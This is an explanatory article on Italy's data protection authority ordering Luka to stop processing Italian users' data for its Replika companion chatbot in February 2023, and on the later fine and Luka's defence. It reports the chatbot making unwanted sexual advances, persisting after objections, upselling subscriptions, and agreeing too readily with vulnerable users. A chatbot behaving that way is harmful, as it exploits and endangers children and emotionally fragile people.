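# Italy's February 2023 emergency order against the Replika chatbot

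## Replika and the order of 2 February 2023

Replika is a companion chatbot that the San Francisco company Luka Inc. released in 2017. On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), ordered Luka to stop using the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante cited risks to children and emotionally fragile people, sexual content, and the lack of any age check. According to Silicon UK's *Italian Regulator Bans AI Chatbot Replika Over Data Concerns*, this appeared to be the first official sanction against the company. That month Luka stopped Replika's erotic conversations for users worldwide, which upset many of them. In April 2025 the Garante confirmed most of its accusations and fined Luka €5 million.

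### The chatbot in early 2023

A Replika user set up a "virtual friend" with an avatar, chose whether it would be a friend, a romantic partner or a mentor, and talked to it by text or voice. According to the Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), Luka advertised on its website and in the app stores that Replika would help people understand their feelings, track their mood, calm their anxiety and work towards goals such as managing stress or finding love.

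The software behind the avatar was a large language model, which produces text by predicting which word is likely to come next. Silicon UK reported that Luka had adapted GPT-3, from the same OpenAI model family as ChatGPT. Luka had been an early OpenAI partner for GPT-3, but by the end of March 2023 it was telling the Garante that it had designed its own models.

The basic app was free, and Luka earned about $2 million a month from paid extras, according to a Reuters report by Pollina and Coulter (2023), *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*. A subscription cost $70 a year and was required to choose the type of relationship, according to *why replika chatbot stopped flirting with users*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Silicon UK reports that subscribers also got a more intelligent chatbot, customisable avatars, voice calls, augmented reality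 and sexting. Users call the sexual conversations erotic roleplay, or ERP. Late in 2022, some people complained that even the free version was making unwanted sexual remarks.

Replika probably had more than 10 million users worldwide at the time. The lawyers Hardy and Allnutt (2023) give that figure as a belief rather than a count in *Replika, a ‘virtual friendship’ AI chatbot, receives GDPR ban and threatened fine*. Luka later told the Garante that its Italian users were a minimal proportion of the total, so the order directly affected only a small part of the business.

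### The Garante and the law it applies

The Garante is an independent public body with a four-member board, including its president. It enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person. "Processing" means almost anything a company can do with that information, such as collecting, storing, reading, analysing or deleting it.

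The GDPR applies to a company that offers a service to people in the EU, even if the company has no office in Europe. A company with a European base deals mainly with the authority of the country where that base is, while one without a European base can face action from each member state's authority on that state's own territory. The Garante treated Luka as having no European base, which Luka later disputed.

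In data protection law, the *controller* is the person or company that decides why and how to use personal data and is legally responsible for that use. The Garante identified Luka as the controller for Replika.

A controller needs a *legal basis* for everything it does with personal data. The GDPR allows six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, and the controller's own legitimate interests where these are not outweighed by the person's rights. For a chat service, the most obvious basis is the contract, since the company cannot provide the service without handling the user's messages. The controller has to choose a basis before it starts handling the data. The Garante made this point in its final decision on the case, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) (from here on, the 2025 decision), relying on guidelines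 from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities.

*Transparency* means that the controller must tell people, in plain language, what it does with their data, for what purpose, on which legal basis and for how long. Companies usually do this in a privacy policy.

*Protection by design* requires the controller to build safeguards into the product, both while planning it and while running it, in proportion to the risks, the cost and the state of the technology. The safeguards must implement rules such as data minimisation, under which a controller may use only the data it needs for its stated purpose. A controller can breach the duty of protection by design before anyone is harmed, by launching a product without adequate safeguards.

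To enforce these rules, the Garante can demand information, order a company to change its practices, limit or forbid processing, and impose fines. It has no general mandate to judge whether a product is safe or a conversation is suitable for a child, so it had to frame its worries about Replika as questions of data law. But Jen Persson, director of the children's privacy group Defend Digital Me, told Pollina and Coulter that tools designed to influence a child's mood should count as health products and meet strict safety standards.

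### From press reports to a signed order

The case began when media outlets tested Replika and described the results in detail. The Garante cited those tests at the start of its order. It then did its own checks and found that the sign-up process asked only for a name, an email address and gender, and that nothing happened when a user told the chatbot outright that he or she was under age. It also noted app store reviews in which users complained of sexually inappropriate replies. The order mentions no exchange with Luka beforehand, and the Garante invited the company to explain itself afterwards.

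The president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed the order alone. The board normally decides, but the Garante's internal rules let the president act in its place when a case is so urgent that the board cannot meet in time. The board must then ratify the measure at its next suitable meeting, held within thirty days. If it does not, the measure loses its effect from the moment it was adopted.

For the Replika order, the limit therefore fell in early March 2023. The ratification is hard to find. In its 2025 decision, which retells the case from the start, the Garante attributes the order to the president under the urgency rule and does not mention a vote by the board. The president used the same rule against OpenAI over ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, but in that case the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) gives 8 April as the date the board ratified the measure.

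Even so, the board very probably ratified the Replika order, though the date of the vote is missing. The Garante suspended the order on conditions in June 2023, which would have made no sense if the order had lapsed in March. Luka also had good reason to point out a missing ratification, but it never does so in its letters, as the Garante summarises them.

### What the order required, and by when

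In the operative part of the order, the Garante imposed a "provisional limitation" on Luka's processing of the personal data of users in Italy. This is a temporary instruction to stop using personal data, which regulators can give under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR while they investigate. The limitation took effect on the day Luka received the order, and the Garante reserved any further decision until the end of the investigation.

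The limitation covered adults as well as children. The Garante's reasons were that Luka could not tell which users were minors and that some of the alleged violations, such as the defects in the privacy policy, affected everybody. The limitation applied to users in Italy, whatever their nationality, so headlines about "Italian users" are slightly inaccurate.

Luka had to stop processing on the day the order arrived. Separately, the Garante asked it to report within 20 days of receipt what it had done to comply, and to submit anything that might justify the violations. Many accounts misread this reporting deadline as a deadline for complying with the ban. The DeepLearning.AI article says the regulator told Luka to stop processing by 23 February or pay a fine. Hardy and Allnutt correctly call the ban immediate, but say Luka would face a fine if it failed to comply within 20 days. Pollina and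 Coulter reported the deadline correctly on the day of the announcement.

The Garante's president signed the order on Thursday 2 February, but some accounts wrongly give the date as Friday 3 February, when the Garante announced it. One is the DeepLearning.AI article, whose deadline of 23 February is evidently 20 days from the announcement. The 20 days ran from when Luka received the order, and neither the order nor the 2025 decision gives that date. Luka's first reply is dated 3 March, 29 days after the signature, so it is unclear whether the company reported on time.

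Disobeying the limitation would have been a criminal offence under section 170 of Italy's data protection code. Luka could also have been fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. Failing to answer the request for information carried a fine under the same provision. Luka's revenue was around $24 million a year, so 4% would have been about $1 million and the maximum fine would have been €20 million, close to a full year's revenue. The €5 million fine of 2025 was for the violations that the investigation confirmed, not for ignoring the Garante.

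Luka could also have challenged the order in an ordinary court. As a claimant based abroad, it had 60 days to do so instead of the usual 30. The Garante's account of the following months mentions no such challenge, only Luka's requests that the Garante lift the order.

The order imposed only a limitation on Luka's processing of data from users in Italy. It did not require Luka to install an age check, remove any type of conversation or delete the data it already held. Here too, some summaries go further than the text. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued provisional order banning Luka/Replika from processing Italian users' data*, an entry in an online tracker of technology regulation, reports that the Garante required Luka to update its policies and protect children under 13. The Garante did criticise Luka on these points, but it made no specific demands until June.

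### Why a limit on data amounts to a ban

Formally, the Garante restricted what Luka could do with data, not the app itself. Many online services can keep operating under such a restriction. A news site, for example, can still show articles to its readers without using their data.

A companion chatbot cannot work without processing personal data. Luka told the Garante in May 2023 that Replika's model analyses each message a user sends and generates a reply from the latest messages in the conversation. The system also uses a database that can hold the user's profile, topics of conversation, questions, and preferences or interests. Each of these steps involves processing personal data. Replika could not answer users without reading their messages, or identify them without looking up stored information.

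So the only practical way to comply was to switch the service off in Italy, and Luka told the Garante that it had promptly blocked access from there through both the app and the website. The Garante later described the measure the same way, writing in *AI*, its press release on the 2025 fine, that it had ordered the "blocking" of the application in February 2023.

### Dates

- **2 February 2023:** The president of the Garante signs the order (measure no. 39).
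- **3 February 2023:** The Garante announces the order.
- **February 2023:** Luka stops erotic roleplay for users worldwide.
- **3 March 2023:** Luka informs the Garante that it has blocked access to Replika from Italy.
- **March 2023:** Luka restores erotic roleplay for users who joined before February.
- **31 March 2023:** Luka asks the Garante to lift the order, and repeats the request on 26 April.
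- **6 April 2023:** The Garante sends Luka a detailed list of questions, which Luka answers on 8 May.
- **31 May 2023:** The Garante hears Luka in person.
- **22 June 2023:** The Garante suspends the order on conditions (measure no. 280).
- **14 July 2023:** Luka reports that it has met the conditions.
- **27 February 2024:** The Garante notifies Luka of the alleged violations and opens formal proceedings.
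- **10 April 2025:** The Garante adopts its final decision (no. 232).
- **19 May 2025:** The Garante announces the €5 million fine and a new inquiry into how Luka trains its model.
- **Since then:** A court challenge to the 2025 decision is pending, according to an undated note on the Garante's website.

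## The regulator's case, and how much of it was later confirmed

The Garante's case in February 2023 was mainly about children. It argued that Luka let them sign up for a chatbot that could turn sexual, did nothing when they gave their age, and failed to explain what it did with users' data or on what legal basis. It was also worried about emotionally fragile people of any age. The evidence for these points was uneven. The Garante checked some itself, took others from journalists and app store reviews, and inferred the rest from Luka's documents and Italian law.

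### No barrier to children

The order's best-supported ground is the lack of an age check, because the Garante itself tested the sign-up process. Luka asked only for a name, an email address and gender, so it could not tell children from adults. Luka later said that an age gate had existed before the order, but the Garante stood by its finding.

The Garante also checked for itself that the chatbot did not react when a user admitted to being a minor. This is arguably more serious than the missing question at sign-up, because children can easily type a false date of birth, whereas here the system ignored a user who was volunteering the truth. The Garante added that the replies were "clearly at odds" with the protection children are entitled to. But it published no transcripts and did not say how many conversations it had tried, so outsiders cannot judge how explicit the replies were or how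 often they occurred.

Luka's stated age limits also conflicted. Both main app stores classed Replika as suitable for people over 17. In its terms of service, Luka banned children under 13 and required those under 18 to have permission from a parent or guardian. In its privacy policy, it mentioned only children under 13, whose data it said it did not knowingly collect. A 15-year-old was therefore too young according to the app stores but allowed to use Replika with permission under the terms, and Luka did not ask for that permission at sign-up.

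### Sexual replies

On sexual content, the Garante relied more heavily on other people's reports. It cited press tests in which the chatbot gave children "utterly inappropriate" replies, and "several" app store reviews that complained of sexual material.

It is unclear which press tests these were, because the Garante named no outlet in the order or in the 2025 decision. Ilaria Garaci's commentary on the order also refers only to various press articles. It appeared in Orlando and Imbruglia's *Diritto e nuove tecnologie* (2023), a column on technology law in an Italian journal. Without the originals, readers cannot check whether the journalists posed as children, what they typed, or whether they provoked the replies. The Garante's own check examined many of the same issues, so its case did not depend on the press alone.

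Later research supports the complaints in the reviews. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika from the US Google Play Store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. After dropping very short and very long reviews, they kept the 35,105 that a software tool classed as negative. They then used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to find complaints of unwanted sexual behaviour by the chatbot. It flagged 1,040 reviews. Human readers rejected 240 of these as mistakes, leaving 800 for analysis.

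In 177 of the 800 reviews, users complained that the chatbot persisted after they had objected. In 106, they described unwanted exchanges of photos, where the chatbot sent a sexual image or asked for a picture of the user. Another 93 described the chatbot starting a romantic or sexual exchange and then prompting the user to buy a subscription to continue. In 85, users said safeguards had failed. Some had set the relationship to "friend" or "brother" and still received advances. Many reviews were too short to classify in this way.

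Only 21 of the 800 reviewers identified themselves as minors, including one who claimed to be in elementary school. Nobody verified their ages. Still, these reviews make it likely that some children were using Replika and receiving sexual messages, as the Garante alleged.

Such complaints were always a small share of reviews. The 800 reviews are about 0.5% of all those collected, and the monthly share peaked at 2.97%. Namvarpour and colleagues date that peak to December 2023, but their data end in October 2023 and their timeline points to December 2022. If the peak was in December 2022, it came just before the press took up the story, so the coverage is less likely to have prompted the complaints. In that case, it also came a few months after Luka let Replika's avatars send selfies.

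The study is evidence of the kinds of behaviour that users encountered, but its figures do not measure how common that behaviour was. People who write reviews are not typical users, and the study covers the US store, not the Italian one. The researchers excluded reviews of more than 68 tokens (roughly 50 words), which may have been the most detailed. They also checked the complaints that the model flagged but not the tens of thousands of reviews it did not flag, so they probably missed some complaints.

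### A product that acts on mood

Luka advertised Replika as an aid to emotional wellbeing. From this, the Garante reasoned that the advertised features work mainly by acting on a person's mood, and so could increase the risks to people who are already vulnerable.

The inference is plausible, since someone who downloads an app because of anxiety is probably more vulnerable than the average user if the app behaves badly. Some of the reviewers in the later study had come to Replika for this kind of support, and a few reported panic attacks or said that the app had traumatised them. But the Garante cited no clinical research and no count of people harmed, and wrote only that these features "can" increase the risks. It also did not weigh those risks against any benefit to lonely or anxious users. This was the least developed part of the order, although it was the only part that directly addressed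 what a companion chatbot might do to adults.

### The missing legal basis, and why a contract could not fill the gap

The remaining ground was the privacy policy. The Garante found that it left out the essential facts about how Luka used data, particularly children's data, and that nobody could therefore tell which legal basis Luka was relying on.

Luka's privacy policy did say that the company processed data only where this was necessary to provide the service, where the user had consented, or where data protection law otherwise authorised it. In its 2025 decision, the Garante found this insufficient because Luka had not connected any of these reasons to a particular use of data. A user could not tell, for example, whether the storage of a conversation depended on consent or on the contract. The last reason is also not a legal basis under the GDPR, which recognises a legal obligation to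 process data but not a general authorisation.

The Garante ruled that the company could not justify using children's data by saying that a contract required it, because children lack the legal capacity under Italian law to make a contract that involves handing over a substantial amount of personal data.

Garaci considers two ways around this problem and rejects both. Italian law lets minors make small everyday contracts, but she does not consider giving a company this much personal data a small matter. The GDPR also lets older children, from the age of 14 in Italy, consent to online services using their data. That rule covers only services offered directly to children, and Garaci argues that Replika was not one, again because of the amount of data it collected. Her reason is weak, since the amount of data a service collects does not determine whom it is for. But Luka maintained that Replika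 was for adults, so it could hardly have relied on the rule.

### What the Garante confirmed in 2025

The Garante sent Luka its formal charges in February 2024 and ruled on them in April 2025, judging the service as it stood on 2 February 2023. It said it had confirmed "the majority" of the charges. The table compares that ruling with the order, where the Garante listed most of the articles together without matching them to particular facts. The middle column therefore matches them by subject.

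| Charge | Order of February 2023 | Decision of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No identified legal basis | Articles 5 and 6 | Confirmed: Articles 5(1)(a) and 6 |
| Poor transparency | Articles 5 and 13 | Confirmed: Articles 5(1)(a), 12 and 13 |
| No age check | Articles 5 and 25 | Confirmed: Articles 5(1)(c), 24 and 25(1) |
| No valid consent for children's data | Articles 6 and 8 | Not confirmed: Articles 6, 7 and 8 |
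| Unlawful use of sensitive data | Article 9 | Not charged |
| Risk to fragile users from a product that acts on mood | Described, but with no article of its own | Not charged separately |

"Confirmed" here means that the Garante upheld its own accusations. Luka did not submit a defence or request a hearing after the formal notice, so the Garante had only the company's 2023 letters to weigh against its own evidence.

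On legal basis, the Garante found only that Luka had failed to identify its bases for processing users' data by 2 February 2023. *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million* (2025), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, says more broadly that Replika "lacked a legal basis" for the processing. Luka had submitted an impact assessment that named a contract as the basis for the chat and legitimate interest as the basis for developing the model. But the document was undated, so it could not prove that Luka had chosen these bases by the February date. The Garante did not decide whether either basis would have been valid, and so never gave a final ruling on the order's argument about children's contracts.

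On transparency, the Garante found that the privacy policy was available only in English. Luka had not said how long it kept data, had not distinguished between using data for chatting and using it to improve the model, and had not stated that the service was only for adults. These omissions are straightforward, but another of the Garante's criticisms is more debatable. It held that the policy misled users by referring to a transfer of their data to the United States, when Luka had told the regulator that no transfer took place. But Luka also told the regulator that it stored the data on servers in the United States. Its denial seems to have relied on the technical meaning of "transfer" in the GDPR, and an ordinary user would probably have found the policy's description accurate.

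The charge about children's consent failed because the rules on children's consent apply to services offered to children, and the Garante accepted that Replika was for adults only. The Garante reasoned that Luka did not have to find a legal basis for using children's data because Luka was not supposed to be using it at all.

Letting children sign up unchecked also counted against Luka on data minimisation. If the purpose was to serve adults, Luka did not need children's data. The Garante called this excess processing "systematic" and considered it especially risky because the data came from children in highly sensitive conversations.

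The two conclusions are compatible. A bar that sells alcohol only to adults does not need rules for serving children, but it does need to check its customers' ages. The weak point is the premise that Replika was only for adults. Luka's own terms in February 2023 let teenagers use Replika with a parent's permission, as the Garante had noted in the order. When the Garante rejected the consent charge, it did not discuss that clause, and it dismissed the privacy policy's wording on age as an error. If it had held Luka to its published terms, the consent charge would have been stronger and the data minimisation charge weaker, at least for users aged 13 to 17.

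Article 9 restricts the use of especially sensitive data, such as information about a person's health or sex life, which people are likely to discuss with a companion that offers emotional support and sexual roleplay. The Garante cited the article in the order without saying which data it had in mind, then left it out of the formal charges a year later without explanation. The Garante was therefore not quite right to say, in its press release on the fine, that the violations alleged in February 2023 "had indeed occurred".

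Sexual content and emotional harm also figure less in the decision than in the order. The Garante treated sexual replies as a danger to children because there was no age check, not as a violation in themselves. In support, it mentioned "documented cases of self-harm" connected with the chatbot and reported by foreign media, but it gave no names, dates or details. It did not estimate how many Italian children had used Replika.

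### The fine, the new inquiry and the court challenge

The €5 million fine was a quarter of the €20 million maximum and more than a fifth of a year's revenue at the rate Luka was earning in early 2023. The Garante removed the passages on the fine from the published decision, so readers cannot see how it arrived at the figure or how much it attributed to each violation.

The Garante also gave Luka 30 days to correct the remaining faults in its privacy policy and its age check, which was still easy to get round. It did not ban Replika again or impose any new limitation on processing, although Frederick Bingham, a technology lawyer writing for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says that the Garante "reaffirmed its ban". The Garante accepted that Luka had corrected the unclear legal basis in a new privacy policy in February 2024, though Bingham lists this among the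 company's continuing failures.

When it announced the fine, the Garante opened a separate inquiry into the model behind Replika. It asked Luka what kinds of data it had used, how it had assessed the risks and protected the data during development and training, and whether it had anonymised the data or replaced people's names with codes. Luka had said in 2023 that it improved the model with fragments of users' conversations, after removing names and other identifiers and shuffling the fragments. The inquiry could settle whether Luka had a valid legal basis for this, which the 2025 decision left open. The Garante has not announced an outcome in its published material on the case.

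Luka has challenged the 2025 decision in court, according to a note that the Garante added to its press release and to the decision. In the note, the Garante said it would not apply the additional penalty of publishing the full order while the challenge was pending, which probably explains why the passages on the fine are missing. The note was still there in May 2026, but it does not identify the court or Luka's arguments. No ruling has surfaced, and it is unclear whether the case is still pending.

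### Whether privacy law was the right tool

One could object that the Garante used privacy law to police conversation and emotional harm, since the GDPR governs what companies do with data and the Garante's most serious concerns were about what the chatbot said to people.

The outcome of the case partly supports the objection. If Luka had published a clear privacy policy in Italian and installed a working age check, it would have avoided every charge that the Garante confirmed, even if Replika had sent the same sexual messages to adults who did not want them. Bingham supports the Garante's action, but the fine did not address many of his concerns. For example, he criticises Replika for encouraging rapid emotional bonding through talk of love, virtual gifts and frequent affectionate messages.

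The Garante based its answer on the duty of protection by design in Article 25, which covers risks to people's "rights and freedoms" as well as data leaks. In the 2025 decision, it counted replies unsuited to a child's development among the risks that the GDPR is "intended to limit". Replika produces each reply by processing what the user has written, so on this view a harmful reply results from the processing. The Garante also cited European guidelines under which companies should consider the needs of children and other vulnerable groups when designing their systems.

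This answer is convincing for the age check, because Luka was using children's data without having considered whether it should, and a basic safeguard would have reduced the risk. It is less convincing as a general principle, because the same reasoning could make almost any harm caused by an app that handles personal data a privacy violation. The Garante stopped well short of that. It raised the wider harms to justify acting urgently and to show how serious the violations were, but it fined Luka for specific failures in handling data.

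Consumer law is a more direct way to deal with manipulative design. In March 2023, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against TikTok over videos of young people harming themselves. According to Orlando and Imbruglia's column, the authority questioned both TikTok's monitoring of content and its use of AI techniques that could unduly influence users. In January 2025, three advocacy groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that Luka had marketed Replika deceptively and designed it to make users emotionally dependent.

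The Garante had already used data law to protect children from harmful content. In January 2021, after a ten-year-old girl in Sicily died imitating a TikTok challenge, it blocked TikTok from using the data of anyone whose age the platform had not established. In July 2026 the Garante fined the US operator of Character.AI, another service for chatting with virtual characters, €158,000 for failings in areas including its privacy notice and its safeguards for minors.

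## Luka's answer to the regulator

Luka complied with the order by blocking Replika in Italy, then spent the spring of 2023 trying to persuade the Garante to lift it. It mainly argued that Replika was a service for adults and already had safeguards against use by children. The record of this defence comes mainly from the Garante's summary of Luka's letters in its 2025 decision.

### From the block to the hearing

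In its letter of 3 March 2023 reporting the block, Luka promised the Garante stronger age checks "in addition to the age gate tools already in use", software to detect children from what they wrote, better filtering of inappropriate content and a revised privacy policy.

Luka asked the Garante to lift the order on 31 March. It said it had added an age gate to every sign-up page, requiring users to enter an adult's date of birth to register. It said it had also added a cooling-off period, meant to stop users who were refused from immediately entering another date. Luka repeated the request on 26 April with the same arguments.

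The Garante sent Luka a list of questions. Luka's answer of 8 May contains most of its legal defence. The Garante heard the company on 31 May, and Luka sent another letter on 14 June.

### A service for adults

Luka told the Garante that the minimum age for Replika was 18. The app was rated 17+ in Apple's store only because Apple allowed no higher rating. The privacy policy mentioned children under 13 because a US federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, required it, and Luka said this did not contradict the limit of 18.

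The Garante accepted that Replika was for adults, so it dropped the charge about children's consent. But it held that Luka should have told users aged 13 to 17 that they were excluded, and that the company made this clear only later.

US law might explain the line in Luka's privacy policy, but it does not explain the terms of service, which admitted teenagers with a parent's permission. That rule was already in place a year before the order, when Safer Schools (2022), a British online safety service, described it to parents. Luka revised its terms on 7 February 2023, five days after the Garante's president signed the order, but the Garante does not describe the changes. The regulator's summaries contain no sign that Luka ever explained the clause on parental permission.

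The point about Apple's rating is fair but limited, because a 17+ rating still allows 17-year-olds and has no effect on people who sign up through the website.

Luka also said that it had put all adult content behind a paywall, out of children's reach. But in the tests by Safer Schools, the chatbot described graphic sexual behaviour unprompted in "Friend" mode, the only relationship available without paying. Users of the free version were still complaining of sexual remarks in late 2022. A paywall is also a poor age check, because it keeps out only the children who cannot pay.

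### Whether Replika already had an age gate

Luka told the Garante in May 2023 that the mobile app had refused users under 18 before the order. But the Garante concluded that anyone could register without an age check until 2 February 2023, and that Luka introduced one only in response to the order. In its 2025 decision, the Garante did not specify whether it had tested the app or the website, or discuss Luka's claim about the app separately.

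Both accounts could be partly right. When Safer Schools tested Replika in January 2022, the app turned away users who gave an age under 13, while the desktop version had no age check. If that was still the case a year later, the Garante's staff could have signed up on the website without giving an age, and Luka could truthfully say that its app had an age check, though the minimum age would have been 13, not 18.

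Luka's own documents make it unlikely that Replika had an earlier age gate at 18. According to Replika's privacy policy (2023), as it stood online on 6 February, users had to give only a first name and an email address, and could choose to add a birthday when they edited their profile. A gate at 18 would also have shut out the teenagers whom the terms of service allowed to use the app. In March, Luka reported that it had introduced an age gate on "all" its sign-up pages, which implies that some had lacked one.

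Luka could have supported its claim with screenshots or an old version of the app, but the Garante lists only two versions of the privacy policy and an impact assessment as enclosures to the May letter. Mozilla's *Replika* (2024), a privacy review from the foundation behind the Firefox browser, also suggests that the app began asking about age only after the order, but the reviewers relied on the Garante for what had happened before the order.

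The most likely explanation is that the app had a check for under-13s and the website had none. Even if Luka was right about the app, this would not address the Garante's other finding, that the chatbot carried on as normal when a user said they were a minor.

### The legal basis for using conversations

Luka relied on its contract with the user as the legal basis for the chats. This is a strong argument for adults, but for children it depended on an age check that Luka did not have. The Garante held that Luka had a duty to verify whether users could legally make a contract, and that the lack of a common European standard for checking age did not excuse it from that duty.

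Luka relied on its legitimate interests as the legal basis for developing its language model. A company that relies on this basis should normally show that its interest is legitimate, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that people's rights do not outweigh it. The Garante found no such assessment in Luka's documents.

Luka also said that it used no personal data to develop the model, because it first removed identifying details from fragments of conversation. This is hard to reconcile with its reliance on legitimate interests, since a company that uses no personal data does not need a legal basis. But removing the details is itself a use of personal data, so Luka needed a legal basis for at least that step. Luka had also told users in Replika's privacy policy that it collected their messages partly to train its models.

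### Sensitive information

Luka denied that it collected sensitive data. It argued that users who told Replika about their health or sex life did so spontaneously, and that this amounted to explicit consent. The Garante never ruled on the argument because it had left sensitive data out of the formal charges.

The argument is doubtful because confiding in a chatbot is not obviously the same as explicitly agreeing to let a company use the information, especially when the company advertises the chatbot as a way to manage anxiety. In Replika's privacy policy, Luka discouraged users from sharing medical information, but it also kept a history of their moods.

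The policy also allowed Luka to store a "Face Recognition fingerprint" of people whom users mentioned, so that Replika could recognise them in pictures. Under the GDPR, biometric data used to identify someone is sensitive data. Luka could hardly claim that these people had chosen to share it, since many of them may never have used Replika.

By early 2024 Luka had put its argument in its privacy policy, which said that users consented to Luka's use of any sensitive information they provided. Mozilla wanted Luka to get separate, explicit consent before training its models on conversations containing such information.

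### Safeguards for people in distress

The Garante had also cited the risk to emotionally fragile users. Luka answered that it had trained its models to avoid inappropriate replies and had built filters for phrases associated with self-harm, insults or murder. When a filter detected one, the chatbot would, for example, change the subject or suggest self-help resources.

Luka gave more detail in Replika's blog post *Creating a safe Replika experience*, apparently from April 2023. Its software sorted every message into one of five classes: safe, unsafe, romantic, insult or self-harm. If a message concerned self-harm, Replika chose a reply that staff had prepared instead of generating one. A "Get Help" button led to crisis hotlines and to calming exercises that Luka had designed with therapists.

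At least some of these safeguards existed before the order. Safer Schools reported in 2022 that Replika directed users who mentioned self-harm to help services.

In the same post, Luka acknowledged that users' ratings could teach the model to agree with people too readily. It also said Replika tended to take remarks at face value, so it might agree with someone who wrote "I'm not good enough". This supports the Garante's concern about fragile users, although it does not show how often such replies occurred. The Garante did not assess these safeguards in the 2025 decision.

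### Whether the case belonged to the Dutch regulator

Luka also argued that the Garante was the wrong authority to lead the case. In its letter of 8 May, Luka said that its only EU base was in the Netherlands and that employees there took part in decisions about personal data and the language models worldwide, including decisions that affected Italian users. If so, the GDPR's rule for companies with an EU base would have made the Dutch authority the lead, in cooperation with the Garante.

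The Garante rejected this for lack of proof. Luka had not given the name or registered office of any Dutch company and had sent no supporting documents, so the Garante could not ask the Dutch authority to check. Luka's privacy policies and terms of service did not mention the Netherlands, and the terms described Luka as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. Under the GDPR, a base does not have to be a separate company, so a permanent office with staff might have been enough, but Luka did not document one.

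The Garante therefore based its authority on Luka offering Replika to people in Italy. As proof, it cited Luka's letter of 3 March, in which the company said it had blocked access from Italy.

The letter was weak evidence that Luka was targeting Italy. It shows that people there had been able to use Replika, but the EU's Court of Justice has held, in a judgment the Garante itself cited, that a website's accessibility does not by itself prove that a business is targeting a country. The Garante could have pointed instead to Replika's privacy policy, in which Luka said it was describing its practices in terms of the GDPR and told users they could complain to a supervisory authority.

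Luka could not easily exploit this weakness, because a Dutch base would also have brought it under the GDPR. Its position was also inconsistent. According to the Garante, Luka denied in the same letter that it transferred data to the United States, arguing that the rule for companies established in the EU did not apply.

### The six conditions of June 2023

After the hearing, Luka made a new offer in its letter of 14 June. It promised to end sexual conversations for users in Italy. Once the service reopened there, it would provide a free version and a paid version with romantic but not sexual content. Payment card details would serve as an extra age check for the paid version.

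Luka had asked the Garante to revoke the order. On 22 June the Garante instead suspended it on six conditions. The decision suspended a temporary limit on processing, though Bingham's article for the IAPP describes it as imposing one. On 14 July Luka replied that it had met all six conditions. The table compares Luka's answers with what the Garante had found by April 2025, after checking the service again.

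| Condition | Luka's reply, July 2023 | Garante's findings, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Show users in Italy an updated privacy policy before they register and before they use the service | Built into the sign-up process | Improved, but still only in English and unclear about storage periods and transfers to the United States |
| Put an age gate on all sign-up pages | Done | Present, but users could later change their date of birth without any check |
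| Add a cooling-off period | Set at 24 hours | Possible to get round |
| Give users in Italy an easy way to exercise their data rights | Done | No finding on this condition |
| Submit a plan for keeping out under-18s, possibly with language analysis | Language analysis already in place, asking users who identify themselves as minors to confirm their age | Worked only when users said unambiguously that they were under 18 |
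| Submit a plan for letting users report inappropriate content | Reporting tools already in place | Present, but with no visible effect |

Luka had until 28 July 2023 to meet the first four conditions. It had to submit the two plans 15 days before reopening in Italy and carry them out within 15 days of reopening.

The Garante's conditions went little beyond what Luka had already offered. In March, Luka had reported the age gate, the cooling-off period and a new privacy policy, and had said it was working on ways to detect children during conversations. The Garante did not require Luka to remove sexual content for adults or to settle its legal basis for training the model. Luka's promise to keep sexual conversations out of Italy was not among the conditions either.

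### When Replika reopened in Italy

Replika very probably reopened in Italy, but neither Luka nor the Garante appears to have announced a date. The service was still closed on 14 July 2023, when Luka told the Garante that its new measures would apply "upon reactivation". If that letter counted as submitting the two plans, and Luka observed the 15-day notice period, Replika could have reopened on 29 July at the earliest. In April 2025 the Garante gave Luka 30 days to correct the age check, which would have made little sense if Replika had still been unavailable in Italy.

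The block therefore lasted more than four months, from 3 March at the latest until at least mid-July.

### The second check, and Luka's silence

The Garante's later check shows that Luka had improved the service but had not kept all its assurances. The chatbot now asked users who clearly said they were minors to confirm that they were adults, where it had previously ignored such statements. It still missed less direct signs, although Luka had claimed in Replika's blog post that the system reacted to "any mentions of being underage".

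The age gate depended on users telling the truth. A child who had lied about their age at sign-up could later enter their real date of birth in the profile and keep using Replika. The Garante's findings date from almost two years after Luka's letter of July 2023, and the company may have changed the system in between, so these faults do not prove that the letter was false.

The Garante sent its formal charges four days after Luka published its corrected privacy policy, and Luka never answered them. When the Garante announced the fine in May 2025, Luka did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to Insurance Journal.

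It is unclear why Luka stayed silent, but the silence weakened its position. Its claims about the earlier age gate, the paywall and the Dutch office might have helped its case, but it made them in its 2023 letters and did not support them with evidence. Its pending court challenge may give it another chance to do so.

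## The users' reaction, and whether the order caused it

Users in Italy lost access to Replika when Luka blocked it there. Users elsewhere kept the app, but from early February 2023 it no longer allowed erotic roleplay. Nearly all the published accounts of grief and anger come from users outside Italy. First-hand accounts from Italy are hard to find, no doubt partly because Luka had few users there. Italians who had used erotic roleplay may not have got it back when the service reopened, since Luka had promised the Garante in June 2023 to prevent sexual conversations in Italy.

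### What changed in early February

Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver, had used Replika for three years and had designated his chatbot, Lily Rose, as his wife in the app. According to Tong's March 2023 Reuters report, *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, the chatbot began rebuffing him one day in early February. Replika now answered sexual suggestions with lines such as "Let's do something we're both comfortable with."

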